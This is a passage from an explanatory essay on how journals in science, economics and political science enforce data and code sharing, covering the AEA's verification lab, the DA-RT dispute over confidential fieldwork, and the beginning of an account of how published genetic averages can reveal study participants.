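### Comparing journals with and without rules

These differences between fields are one reason SCORE's comparison of strict and lax journals is only weak evidence of the rules' effect. Journals with rules also differ in other ways. Stodden and colleagues found in their earlier survey that journals with more citations per paper, and those run by scientific societies, were more likely to have rules on data and code. Such journals may also attract more careful authors or have more staff to follow up with them. Authors who would rather not share their data or code can also submit to a journal without such rules.

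High success rates at journals with strict rules therefore need careful interpretation. Brodeur (2026) and 375 co-authors reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 economics and political science papers, but all the papers came from journals that require sharing, so the study has no comparison group from journals without a rule. None of these studies assigned rules to journals at random, though the *Cognition* study comes closest to isolating a rule's effect.

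The request rule at *Science* is easier to judge in one respect, because anyone could test whether it was followed. Readers were supposed to be able to get the data and code behind any paper, but for 56% of the sample they couldn't. The rule failed in those cases, whatever would have happened without it. It is less clear how much the rule helped. Stodden, Seiler and Ma call it an improvement over having no policy, which is plausible, since authors who are obliged to share will find it harder to refuse. But some of the authors who sent files would presumably have done so anyway.

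The studies also suggest that a journal gains more from requiring release before publication than from wording the obligation more firmly. Before publication, the author still has the files at hand and wants something from the editor. Two years later, neither may be the case, and the person asking is a stranger with no power over the author. An editor could punish authors who ignore requests, but would have to hear about each case and decide whether the request was reasonable.

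### The present policy

*Science* has since dropped the request rule. In January 2017 it adopted Level 2 of the TOP guidelines, which requires authors to deposit data and code in a trusted archive. It also required papers submitted from January 2018 onward to state where their data are. Yeston adds that the journal forbids embargoes, so authors cannot deposit data and keep them locked after publication, as crystallographers once could. Readers who can't get the data can complain by email.

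The journal summarises its current rule in *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), a dataset it released about its own papers. All data and code must be in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security or personal privacy. To measure compliance, *Science* hired DataSeer, a company whose software scanned the 2,680 research papers the journal published from 2021 to 2024. Every paper had a data statement, and 69% shared data. Another 6% had no data to share, so about a quarter apparently had data but did not share them. Among papers that produced code, 41% shared it.

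The software makes some errors that understate sharing and others that overstate it. It counts a paper as having produced code if the text mentions a programming environment or certain kinds of software, so it probably includes some authors who only used a standard package and had no code of their own to release. It also counts a link to a repository as sharing without checking whether the files are complete. At *Cognition*, more than a third of the datasets that authors had declared available under the new rule failed that check.

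According to Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, found the first results encouraging. They compare well with those of the publisher Taylor and Francis, where 24% of papers shared data and 8% of those with code shared it. At the open-access publisher PLOS, the figures were 74% and 29%. But the rule at *Science* is compulsory, and by this count most authors with code to release did not comply. Editors seem to check that the statement is there more reliably than they check what it refers to.

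The journal's own review of the results found more specific gaps, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*. Authors often left out the values behind their graphs or the code needed to run a software package. Some pointed to data that would become public only after the paper did. For 2026, *Science* planned stricter requirements for the values behind graphs. It also planned to have software fill in the life-science reporting checklist, which authors had found slow and confusing to complete by hand.

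## Economics: from posted files to checks before publication

Economics journals tried the same two rules as *Science*, first requiring authors to supply their files on request and later requiring them to deposit the files. Some journals then began rerunning authors' analyses before publication. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and seven other journals, runs the largest such operation. It began in 2019, 33 years after a study in the *Review* showed that mistakes were common in published economics.

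### The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* project

At first, journals left readers to check each other's work. In 1975 the editors of the *Journal of Political Economy* asked authors to supply their data to other scholars on request, and announced a section for papers that confirmed or contradicted earlier results. Sabet (2023), in *Reproducibility and Data Policy for Small (Open) Journals*, counts only six replications in the journal between 1976 and 1999. Replicating a paper was slow without the original files and did little for an economist's career. Colleagues could take it as a sign that the economist had no ideas of their own, or as a personal attack.

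William Dewald, who edited the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* from 1975 to 1983, introduced a rule in 1982 that the journal would ask authors for their data and programs and pass them on to readers who wanted them. Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson then spent two years gathering files and trying to reproduce the published results. For comparison, they also wrote to authors whose articles had appeared before the rule. About 34% of those earlier authors sent data and code, compared with 74% of the later ones.

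Some of that difference probably arose because the earlier authors had finished their work longer ago. Anderson and Dewald (1994), in *Replication and scientific standards in economics a decade later*, recalled that data often disappeared in the long interval between finishing the research and publishing the article. One author in the project had lost or destroyed the data while the journal was still reviewing the paper.

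Most of the files that did arrive were hard to use. The team examined 54 datasets and found eight good enough to try to reproduce the results. Sabet reports that they succeeded for five. The most common fault was that authors had not said exactly where their numbers came from. This matters because government agencies keep revising their figures for past years. A checker who looks up consumer spending for 1975 in a later edition of the same publication may find a different number from the one the author used.

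Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986), in *Replication in Empirical Economics*, concluded that inadvertent errors were common in published articles. They had few complete datasets, all from one journal, but later, larger studies have supported their conclusion. They also noticed that authors found their own mistakes while preparing their files to send. A rule that makes authors prepare files may therefore prevent some errors even if nobody opens them.

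After a change of editors, the journal dropped the policy and discarded the floppy disks that held the project's archive. It didn't bring the policy back until 1996. The US National Science Foundation offered other journals a free archive, but their editors declined to use it. Sabet finds this puzzling, since cost cannot have been the reason. Anderson, Greene and colleagues (2008), in *The role of data/code archives in the future of economic research*, thought that respect for the scientific method was not enough to motivate either economists or editors.

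### The *American Economic Review* tightens its rule

The *Review* published the 1986 study, and in the same issue its editors announced a policy requiring authors to document their data and provide them on request.

B. D. McCullough and Hrishikesh Vinod tested this in a 2003 paper in the *Review*. Their main subject was statistical software, which sometimes gave wrong answers to difficult estimation problems, and they wanted to know how far published results depended on the program an author had used. They requested the files for the empirical articles in the June 1999 issue. Hinz and Zigova (2025), in *Replications and Research Data*, report that for half of the articles, the authors sent nothing or sent incomplete material. After several months and many requests, one author supplied six diskettes with over 400 files and no guide to their contents. McCullough and Vinod counted that author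 as "completely noncompliant".

They urged journals to make authors deposit data and code in the journal's own archive, which only three economics journals did at the time. The *Review* responded quickly. Its editor, Ben Bernanke, announced a compulsory policy, and from the first issue of 2005 authors had to hand over data and code before publication. *Econometrica* adopted a similar rule the same year, and the *Journal of Political Economy* followed in 2006. Hinz and Zigova cite a study of randomly chosen articles from the *Review*'s 2006–2008 issues, which found that a reader could replicate 79% of them without contacting the author.

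The policy did not cover *Papers and Proceedings*, the *Review*'s annual issue of short papers from the AEA's annual meeting. One of these papers, "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010) by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that economies grew much more slowly once public debt passed 90% of national income. Politicians widely cited it when arguing for budget cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and found several problems, including a formula that left out five countries. The episode drew criticism to the exemption, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *replication and transparency*. The AEA has since extended its policy to *Papers and Proceedings*, although it reviews those papers less thoroughly than the rest.

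A more general weakness was that nobody at the journal ran the code. Hoynes (2023), a former co-editor of the *Review*, says in *Reproducibility in Economics* that the early policy worked on the honour system. Staff did little more than confirm that authors had uploaded something. When the AEA eventually checked, it found that packages were often incomplete or too poorly documented for others to use.

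In *Reproduce to Validate*, Herbert, Kingi, Stanchi and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 152 articles from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, another AEA journal, which had required authors to post files since it began in 2009. They fully reproduced 68 of the articles (45%). They partly reproduced another 66, often after complicated changes to the code. The rule got authors to post their files, but for more than half of these articles, the files were not enough to reproduce all the published results.

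### What the data editor's staff do

In 2017 the AEA advertised for a data editor to design an archiving strategy, work out how many staff and computers it needed, and oversee the hiring. IASSIST (2017), an association of data professionals, circulated the advertisement. Hoynes explains that the AEA had money to spare and wanted a working researcher in the post rather than just more office staff. The AEA chose Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell University, who started in 2018.

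The new policy followed in July 2019. *The AEA's New Data Policy* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the announcement. The data editor would regularly ask for the raw data and all the programs that turned them into the analysis file, because authors had often posted only a cleaned dataset and the programs for the last few steps. The AEA would also review the materials earlier, while it could still withhold acceptance.

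Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, describe how the check works. After an editor accepts a paper on condition that the files pass, the paper's authors upload a replication package to the AEA's repository, including a README that explains where the data came from and how to run the programs. A lab at Cornell then assigns the case to the next available student, nearly always an undergraduate.

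The student first reads the README to check whether a stranger could tell where each dataset came from, what it costs and how to apply for it. The student does this even when the package includes all the data, and it is among the longest parts of the job because some papers combine several dozen sources. The student also checks whether the package seems to contain the code for every table and figure. Code is often missing, sometimes for a central result. The lab then decides whether the student has the skills, software, computing power and access needed to run the analysis. If not, it reassigns the case to a more experienced student or an outside partner.

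Next the student follows the authors' instructions as closely as possible. This can mean starting a single program that runs everything else, but if the package is poorly made, the student may have to run dozens of programs in turn, copy numbers into tables by hand and redraw maps. The student compares the output with the manuscript and writes a report on what worked and what didn't. A more experienced student reviews the report, then Vilhuber does, before it goes to the authors. The students are not allowed to contact authors, and the lab teaches them to write tactfully because the authors are often well-known professors.

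Most reports list changes to make, usually small ones such as a fuller description of how to get a dataset or a fix for a program that fails because a folder is missing. If important tables did not reproduce, the authors submit a corrected package and the same student tries again where possible. In one recent year the lab received 529 requests for 415 manuscripts, so most papers needed only one round. A case typically stays with a student for 10 to 14 days, and the median time to full acceptance is four to six weeks. The accepted package becomes the official version. Under the American Economic Association's current policy, authors who later want to correct it must use a separate revision procedure.

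Applicants to the lab need some experience with statistical software but don't have to be good programmers. Trainees learn on practice cases. The first is an invented article whose code fails because it needs an add-on that the README doesn't mention. Another uses confidential Scandinavian records, and trainees must write a full report without running any code.

For authors, the process can add months. Seibold, whose paper appeared in the *Review* in 2021, received conditional acceptance in June 2020 and submitted the package in August. The data editor asked for revisions in October, and final acceptance came in December. Seibold had to spend a week at the German state pension fund, which held the data, to rerun the whole analysis. While preparing the package, Seibold found a small error in the results, as some authors in Dewald's study had, and reported it to the editor.

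By mid-2026 the AEA Data Editor had received about 2,791 manuscripts, and the lab was handling some 400 articles a year. A total of 201 undergraduates had worked there. The lab had sent authors 4,470 reports, but this number is hard to interpret because Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, had already given a total of 4,440 in April 2025, when there were 2,389 manuscripts. About 400 more manuscripts cannot have produced only 30 more reports, so the two totals must count reports differently.

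### A test of 110 recent papers

The best evidence on how well economists' packages now work comes from the Institute for Replication, a network that organises large-scale reproductions. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. Many of the teams formed at "replication games", one-day events where three to five researchers from the same subfield work on a paper chosen in advance from a short list. They then continued at home, and the average team put in 13 working days.

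As noted in the previous section, more than 85% of the claims were reproducible. In the other cases, data or code were missing, or the code failed or gave different numbers. The teams repaired broken file paths and installed missing add-ons without counting these problems as failures, so a stricter test would have given a lower rate.

The teams also tested robustness, for instance by adding control variables, dropping outliers or measuring the outcome differently. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant (p < 0.05), 72% remained significant with the same sign. The share was 78% when teams changed how the main explanatory variable was measured, but 45% when they changed the outcome variable.

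The median effect was 99% as large after reanalysis as before, but many results lost their significance. One reason may be that many of these were close to the significance threshold to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues found a jump in the number of published test statistics just above the threshold, which they read as strong evidence of publication bias. The reanalyses showed no such jump. Some results were probably published because they happened to clear the threshold, and a small change in method was then enough to push them back under it. Only three papers lost all their significant results.

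These rates are probably close to the best the two fields can do at present. The sample was not random, and it favoured papers with public data in prestigious journals that enforce a sharing rule. Brodeur and colleagues suggest treating the reproducibility rate as an optimistic upper bound. Teams could have pushed the rates down by choosing papers whose results they distrusted, but only 3.6% gave that as a reason for their choice. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% figure would probably have been lower if experts had checked every paper.

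The study does not establish how much of the 85% is due to data editors. Three of the 12 journals do not rerun analyses, but the study didn't compare them with the others in a way that would settle the question. The share of papers in the 12 journals that came with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to around 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor in that period, much of the gain came within a year of the appointment. The timing suggests that the editors made a difference, though a journal that creates such a post has usually decided to be stricter in other ways too. The increase also shows only that more authors attached files.

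Joan Llull, who has been data editor for several economics journals, said in July 2023 that about 60% of submitted packages still did not reproduce the results before verification, according to Sabet. Their authors knew that somebody would run the code. If most of them then corrected their packages, as the AEA's experience suggests they do, the checks turned many unusable packages into working ones.

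### Who pays for the checks

The AEA pays the students in the Cornell lab and most of the cost of the graduate assistants, and the university contributes computing time and tuition waivers. The wages are modest. In early 2022 students started at $13.45 an hour, and 15 to 20 of them were active in a given week, for up to ten hours each during term. If they had all worked ten hours a week throughout the year, their pay would have come to

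15 to 20 students × 10 hours × 52 weeks × $13.45 ≈ $105,000 to $140,000

or roughly $250 to $340 for each of 415 manuscripts. This is only a rough guide, as students can work longer hours in the summer, and it leaves out Vilhuber, the assistant data editor and the other supervisors, who probably cost more than the students do. Still, it is not a large sum next to the cost of producing an economics paper, which can take several years of a professor's time.

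A journal has to find the money, however, and most have less of it than the AEA. Sabet surveyed the top 100 economics journals in August 2023:

| Rank of journals | Require data and code | Have a data editor |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 100% | 60% |
| Top 25 | 84% | 40% |
| Top 50 | 68% | 24% |
| Top 100 | 58% | 14% |

A journal can adopt a sharing requirement cheaply, but enforcing it costs more. Sabet estimates that a small journal could endorse the common standard, DCAS, and set up a page on a free public repository at almost no cost. Journals can enforce the requirement to different degrees. At *Economic Inquiry*, a member of the editorial board looks over each archive to see that it meets the requirements. This can catch a missing dataset or README, but not code that gives different numbers from those in the paper.

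Hoynes doubts that journals with smaller budgets can copy the AEA. The AEA also has what Hoynes calls market power. It owns so many of the journals in which economists most want to publish that authors will put up with a demanding check. A lower-ranked journal that delayed papers by six weeks might lose some authors to a similar one. The reruns are therefore concentrated in journals whose authors already have the most reason to be careful, and readers know least about the packages in ordinary journals.

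The data editor expects even the AEA to cut its budget for this work in the coming years, and the current money cannot be spent on similar work at other journals.

Authors also do much of the work. Those with research assistants can have them clean up the code, while those without have to do it themselves, so the same rule is harder on economists at poorer universities. The benefit is hard to measure. Hinz and Zigova compared 110 journals over time and estimated that adopting a data policy led to one extra replicated article per journal every five years. The effect was almost seven articles in the top five journals, and at lower-ranked journals only a compulsory policy had a clear effect. That is a small benefit if the purpose of packages is to generate published replications, but economists also use them to try out new statistical methods on old papers, much as crystallographers used deposited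 measurements to improve their software. Vilhuber cites a 2022 study of a common method for evaluating policies, whose author had to exclude 43 papers because the data for their main graph were unavailable.

### What a successful rerun leaves unproved

Data editors' teams run the code and compare the output with the article, but they do not look for coding errors or test robustness. Vilhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a package may be "reproducible, but wrong". A program that mistakenly drops half the sample will drop the same half on every run, so its output will still match the article, as will results computed from invented data.

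Brodeur and colleagues found such errors in about a quarter of the 110 papers they examined, not counting trivial problems such as broken file paths. Many did not affect the conclusions, but others were serious, including large-scale duplication of observations and a treatment variable with the wrong labels. The true share is probably higher, since teams will have missed some errors and many packages lacked the raw data or the code used to clean it.

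Two retractions show what rerunning a paper's code can and cannot catch. In 2021 the *Journal of Finance* retracted a prize-winning paper about two years after publishing it, and Vilhuber and colleagues believe that a rerun before publication would have caught the problem. The *American Economic Review* published the other paper in 2022, three years after the AEA began its checks, and retracted it in 2023, only the second retraction in the journal's history. Critics had found an error in the code and, more importantly, had shown that the main results changed under other reasonable analyses. A rerun could not have exposed either fault, but the critics could examine the code because the authors had submitted it.

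Looking for this kind of problem before publication would take far more work. A student who has a case for two weeks at ten hours a week spends at most 20 hours on it, while the average team in Brodeur's project spent 13 working days. The work also requires someone who knows the subject well enough to judge which alternative analyses are reasonable, and an undergraduate with 20 hours of training usually doesn't.

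## Political science: verification and the dispute over fieldwork data

Political scientists collect more of their own data than economists do. They run surveys, code speeches and interview people, sometimes in places where it is dangerous to talk to a researcher. In 2015 the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS), one of the field's leading journals, brought in outsiders to rerun its authors' analyses before publication, four years before the American Economic Association began similar checks. Around the same time, a group of editors tried to require openness across the field. More than a thousand political scientists asked them to wait, mainly because they worried the requirement might harm research based on interviews and fieldwork.

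### King's replication standard

In *Replication, Replication*, the Harvard political scientist Gary King (1995) proposed a rule that published work should come with enough information for a third party to replicate its results without asking the author for anything more. (By replication he mostly meant what is now usually called reproducibility.) He cited Dewald's project at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and expected political science to gain even more from such a rule than economics, because economists relied mainly on existing government figures.

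Under the proposal, authors would state in their first footnote where and when they would deposit their data and programs. Editors would check only that the footnote was there, not that the files existed or worked. King thought verification unnecessary because later researchers would correct any errors. AJPS already had a footnote rule, and its editor at the time wrote in *Replication* (1995) that it dated from January 1994.

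King's model policy made the footnote optional for authors with qualitative data, such as interview transcripts. King also allowed exceptions for confidentiality. King and two co-authors had withheld even the regression coefficients from an article on graduate admissions at Harvard, because prospective students could have used them to calculate their expected grades. King accepted that interviews with a small elite might be impossible to anonymise, but thought that few published works raised this problem.

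### How the AJPS check works

In 2012 the journal's editor, Rick Wilson, required authors to post the files for all accepted papers in the AJPS section of the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. *Celebrating Verification, Replication, and Qualitative Research Methods at the AJPS* (Leighley, 2019) recounts that in 2015 Wilson's successor, William Jacoby, also made publication conditional on an outside check. The Odum Institute, a social science centre at the University of North Carolina, agreed to do the work.

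Jacoby and two colleagues described the procedure in a 2017 Inside Higher Ed article, *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?* After initial acceptance, the author uploads the data, the code, a codebook that defines the variables, a README, and instructions for extracting the analysis dataset from its original source. Staff first check for missing files, unlabelled variables, file formats that may not last, and confidential or copyrighted material. They then run the code and return failed packages for correction, much as the American Economic Association's lab later did. The paper receives final acceptance only when the results match those it reports, and the files then become public.

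In the first two years, verification added a median of 53 days to publication, somewhat longer than the economists' check takes. The first report took 20 days, so authors' revisions accounted for much of the rest. Each paper needed about eight hours of staff time, and the Midwest Political Science Association, which owns the journal, paid for the work.

Thompson and Christian, in *Computational reproducibility*, reported that only 11 of the more than 340 articles the institute had handled by May 2021 passed at the first attempt. Authors resubmitted 2.29 times on average, and staff time had fallen to about six hours a paper. Thompson and Christian looked more closely at 105 manuscripts from 2017 to 2019, whose packages averaged 11 files and almost 2,700 lines of code. Typical faults were undocumented variables, missing blocks of code, and file paths that worked only on the author's computer.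 Only 12 of the 105 corresponding authors had been through the process before.

The pass rate makes the papers look worse than they were. Jacoby and colleagues found that most resubmissions dealt with incomplete files or minor inconsistencies. Among roughly the first hundred papers, only one had problems that might have reversed its acceptance.

A smaller journal found more serious mistakes. *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (Eubank, 2016) describes checks on 24 papers for the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* between 2012 and 2015. The code for 13 papers would not run without errors, and in 14 papers some printed results differed from the output of the authors' own code. Some differences were probably rounding errors, but others were coefficients with the wrong sign or badly wrong counts of observations. The authors had known that somebody would check their work. Each review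 took about six hours and cost roughly $180.

King had expected later researchers to find such errors, but each would have had to spend those six hours for little reward, and until recently AJPS had no regular place to publish what they found. In notices accompanying their *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), the journal's current editors, Dan Reiter and Adam Berinsky, introduced "Correspondence", a format that gives outside scholars up to 4,000 words to challenge the central claims of a recent AJPS article.

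As in economics, a successful check does not show that the data were good. Science Editor (2019) reported that Sarah Brooks of AJPS stressed this limit at a meeting of science editors.

The Cornell Center for Social Sciences now does the verification. According to AJPS's *Guidelines for Accepted Articles*, revised in April 2026, the centre certifies the numerical results in the main text. Authors must first rerun their own code, preferably on a different computer, and send the journal the output.

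### Whether posting or checking made the difference

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) compared AJPS with the field's two other top general journals. They sampled 384 quantitative papers from 2010 to 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude to direct software that downloaded each package, ran it and compared the output with the paper. For papers with usable files, the process took a median of under ten minutes. They counted a paper as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched.

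| Journal | Posting compulsory | Verification | Fully reproducible before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJPS | 2012 | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| *Journal of Politics* | 2015 | 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 2016 | around 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |

The last two columns compare papers from before and after 2015, or 2016 for the *Review*. AJPS probably started higher because its "before" period includes three years of compulsory posting.

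Xu and Yang's figures suggest that posting mattered more than verification, although they give verification most of the credit. The *Journal of Politics* verified nothing for the first six of its eleven "after" years, yet it finished only about three percentage points behind AJPS, well within the margin of error. Of the 147 papers that were not fully reproducible, 109 had no package and 24 relied on restricted data. When Xu and Yang could get the data and run the code, they fully reproduced 94% of papers, and the rate was high in the early years too.

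That 94% is hard to reconcile with Eubank's experience that most papers had mismatches, probably partly because Xu and Yang used an easier test. They ignored figures, descriptive tables and standard errors, and their software repaired coding errors in ten papers. Eubank's checks covered everything in the paper, before authors had corrected anything. So verification may greatly improve a package even if posting explains most of the rise in the table.

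Restricted data are the main remaining obstacle to verification. Authors post their code and whatever data they can, but some analyses depend on files they are not free to share. When quantitative researchers cannot share data, the reason is often a contract. Releasing data from interviews in dangerous places may also put someone at risk.

### A transparency rule for the whole field

In 2010 the American Political Science Association set up a committee on data access and research transparency, which became known as DA-RT. Its leaders were Arthur Lupia, who mostly worked with quantitative data, and Colin Elman, a specialist in qualitative methods. On their proposal, the association's council voted unanimously in October 2012 to change its ethics guide. The Comparative Politics Newsletter reprinted the new text, which gave researchers three obligations:

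- *Data access*: provide the data behind a claim, or explain why that is impossible.
- *Production transparency*: give a full account of how the data came about.
- *Analytic transparency*: show how the conclusions follow from the data.

Researchers could withhold data to protect confidentiality or obey the law. But they had to use restraint in calling sources confidential and "resolve all reasonable doubts in favor of full disclosure".

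Because an ethics guide does not bind journals, a group of editors issued a joint statement in October 2014, which 27 journals had signed by the following September. The signatories promised that from 15 January 2016 they would require authors to put the data they cited in a trusted archive by the time of publication. Authors with restricted data would have to tell the editor when they submitted the paper. The editor could then grant an exemption, with or without conditions, or decline to review the paper.

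Many political scientists learned of the plan only in 2015. That November, six scholars sent the editors the *Petition to Delay DA-RT Implementation* (2015), with about 1,173 signatures. They asked for time to work out what transparency should mean for different kinds of qualitative research. A separate *Letter from distinguished political scientists urging nuanced journal interpretation of JETS policy* called the editors' statement "regrettably silent" on the rights and well-being of the people researchers study. This was a little unfair, since the statement did list confidentiality as a ground for restricting data. But it listed confidentiality alongside classified files and non-disclosure agreements, and did not discuss informants' safety.

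Jeffrey Isaac refused to sign the statement on behalf of *Perspectives on Politics*, one of the association's own journals, and adopted a looser, voluntary policy. He explained the decision to readers in *For a More Public Political Science* (2015), where he questioned whether a lack of transparency was the problem that DA-RT's supporters said it was. The editor of *International Studies Quarterly* signed neither the statement nor the petition, according to Duck of Minerva's *Thoughts on DA-RT* (2015).

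### Interviews about violence

Sarah Parkinson had interviewed members of Palestinian militant organisations in Lebanon, and Elisabeth Wood, one of the six who wrote the petition, had studied the civil war in El Salvador. Parkinson and Wood (2015), in *Transparency in Intensive Research on Violence*, agreed that authors should explain how they gathered and interpreted their evidence, but objected to the demand that they release the evidence itself. Their informants could face torture or death if the wrong people learned what they had said.

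Informants often know this and watch how a researcher behaves. Parkinson's informants taught her to remove the battery from her mobile phone before some interviews, because they believed phones could record and track them. They told her more over the following months and years as they saw that nobody had come to harm.

Removing names from field notes may not protect the people interviewed, because residents can sometimes recognise a village behind its pseudonym. If notes from that village appear in an archive, people there may try to work out who talked, and may punish someone who never met the researcher. Taking out enough detail to prevent this can leave the notes useless.

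Asking participants for permission doesn't solve the problem either, because circumstances change. Some activists in the Arab uprisings proudly let researchers quote them by name, but after a change of regime they were afraid to speak to the same researchers again. Parkinson and Wood ask how someone in 2011 could have given informed consent to a permanent archive without knowing who would be in power in 2015. An activist in hiding may be unable to contact the researcher to withdraw consent, and may learn of the danger too late.

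A deposit rule could also change what informants say. If they expected strangers to read the transcript, many would refuse to talk or would say less, and a responsible researcher would not visit a rebel commander's safe house. Monroe (2018), in *The Rush to Transparency*, feared that the initiative would lead researchers to avoid certain topics altogether. Monroe, who had moved from econometrics to interviewing people in vulnerable situations, also objected on practical grounds that making interviews safe to share takes time, that journals have little room for them, and that those who do the work of collecting data should be the first to use them.

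Parkinson and Wood also doubted that readers could verify much from the notes. Field notes are a researcher's interpretation of conversations, and a reader who was not there lacks much of the context. For example, Scott Straus built a database from interviews with perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. Another scholar could rerun the analysis of that database, but would probably make different decisions when building a new database from the same transcripts.

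This last argument is weaker than the others. If a second reader codes the transcripts differently, that helps show how far the findings depend on the first reader's judgement, which is the purpose of a robustness test. A reader could also check whether a quotation was typical of the interview it came from. Keeping the notes private prevents both checks. Parkinson and Wood accept that some material should be public, such as oral histories whose subjects took part knowing that others would hear them.

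### The argument over exemptions

DA-RT's defenders replied that nobody had proposed putting informants at risk. The newsletter's editors, Matt and Sona Golder, pointed out that all the initiative's documents allowed for ethical and legal limits. DA-RT's draft guidance on qualitative research advised researchers to withhold some interviews even when they had permission to share them, for instance because the informant could not judge the danger. Christensen, a scientist at BITSS, a social science transparency initiative, thought everybody already sympathised with worries about safety. Christensen added that the alternative, letting researchers decide for themselves whether to share, had "demonstrably not worked well so far".

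Sharing rates at all three journals were low before 2015, so Christensen was right about voluntary sharing, at least for quantitative work. But Parkinson and Wood had read the exemption clause and considered it part of the problem.

The first objection was that research on violence normally requires confidentiality, so scholars in that field would have to request an exemption for nearly every paper, while those who analysed public election results would never need one. Researchers would also have a professional incentive to talk informants into agreeing to an archive, because their agreement would ensure that the paper met the journal's rule. Junior scholars would feel this pressure most because they most need publications in leading journals. Parkinson and Wood reported that reviewers or editors had already asked several junior scholars for confidential material.

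They also objected to editors making the decision. An editor who has never worked in a country cannot easily judge how dangerous releasing a set of notes would be there, and the safest choice for an editor in doubt is to reject the paper.

Quantitative researchers with restricted data also have to ask for an exemption, but they can usually show the editor a contract or a law, whereas a fieldworker has to persuade the editor that releasing the data could cause harm. Under the ethics guide, researchers who were unsure of the risk were to favour disclosure, while Parkinson and Wood wanted confidentiality to be the default. Their position seems stronger where lives are at stake, because an author can release notes later if the fears prove groundless, but cannot take them back after publication.

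### What the deliberations concluded

The association's section for qualitative research responded by organising its own inquiry, the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations. Members approved it with 98% of the vote in the winter of 2015–2016. The ten-person steering committee included Parkinson and the editor of *World Politics*, another journal that had not signed. After an open online consultation, the committee appointed thirteen working groups on methods and settings such as ethnography and research under repressive governments. Several hundred political scientists took part over three years.

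*The Qualitative Transparency Deliberations* (2021) reports that participants concluded no single standard of transparency could work for all qualitative research. Many saw value in sharing some source material, but they rejected a uniform rule to share as much as possible and agreed that protecting the people in a study should come before informing its readers. They also broadly agreed that authors should explain how they obtained their evidence, how they reached their conclusions, and what risks the people they studied faced.

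The group on interviews and fieldwork suggested alternatives to full transcripts. *Evidence from Researcher Interactions with Human Participants* (Shesterinina, Pollack and Arriola 2018) lists longer excerpts, the questions the researcher asked, the reasons for choosing particular places and people, and an account of how the project changed. The group advised editors to request these case by case, since even a description of how the researcher found informants can help identify them.

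These practices let a reader judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented. They do much less to expose selective quotation or invented interviews, because the author still chooses what to show. Someone trusted by both sides could read the full notes in private, but even that would break many promises of confidentiality.

### What journals did

Most of the journals that had signed the statement went ahead with it, and by March 2016 the *American Political Science Review*, AJPS and several others had put it into effect. The newsletter's editors knew of only one signatory that had delayed, *Comparative Political Studies*, and it did so only for qualitative articles.

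AJPS wrote separate rules for qualitative work in 2016. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University helped with the rules and checks qualitative papers for the journal. AJPS's *Guidelines for Preparing Verification Files* (2023) allows authors who rely on individual sources to meet most of the requirements with an appendix of annotations. For each central or contested claim, they give an excerpt from the source, typically 100 to 150 words, and a note on how it supports the claim. If they cannot safely provide an excerpt, they explain why and, where feasible, supply a redacted one.

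Leighley reported in *Verification, Verification* in May 2019 that outside checkers had by then verified 195 quantitative papers but only one qualitative paper, a study of nuclear intelligence and international organisations. The journal may have accepted little qualitative work. Jacoby and colleagues had acknowledged that scholars who disliked the policy might be sending their papers elsewhere, in which case the journal's records would contain few complaints from them.

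Leighley also announced a "Protected Access" badge for papers whose data are available only by application to a protected repository. The journal's badges had previously recognised only open data and open materials. The new badge lets authors get credit for a verified paper without making the data public, though it doesn't help those whose data would be too risky to deposit even in a restricted archive.

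AJPS did not adopt the default the critics wanted. It still treats confidentiality as grounds for an exemption. Authors must request the exemption when they first submit the paper, and the editors decide whether to grant it. An exempted article must open with a note about what is missing.

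## Confidential records: checking results without publishing the data

Political scientists who keep their interview notes private mostly have to ask readers to trust them. Researchers who use medical, tax or genetic records have more options, because their results usually come from running a program on a file, and someone with permission can run it again. They can also publish something less revealing than the file. Geneticists released averages for years, assuming that these could not identify anyone, but in 2008 a group working on crime-scene DNA showed that they could.

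### What an average can reveal

To find genes involved in a disease, geneticists compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people commonly differ. Each place, called a marker, usually comes in two versions, A and B. Everyone carries two copies, so the share of A in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. A study would publish the average share of A at each marker for its patients and for its healthy volunteers, and keep the individual records private.

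Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. At each marker they calculated

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's share of A, Pop is the average in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is the average in the mixture. D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. A study's published averages can stand in for M, so the same test can show whether someone took part in the study.

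Suppose a study has 100 patients, one of whom is the person we are looking for, and the other 99 happen to match the reference population exactly. The person then makes up a hundredth of each average:

| Marker | Person (Y) | Reference (Pop) | Study average (M) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.307 | +0.007 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.302 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.396 | +0.004 |

In a real study the other 99 would not match so neatly. Chance would typically move each average by about 0.03, which is several times the person's own effect, so a single marker is useless. But chance lowers D about as often as it raises it, while the person's own contribution always raises it. Over many markers the chance part mostly cancels out. Homer and colleagues therefore used the statistic

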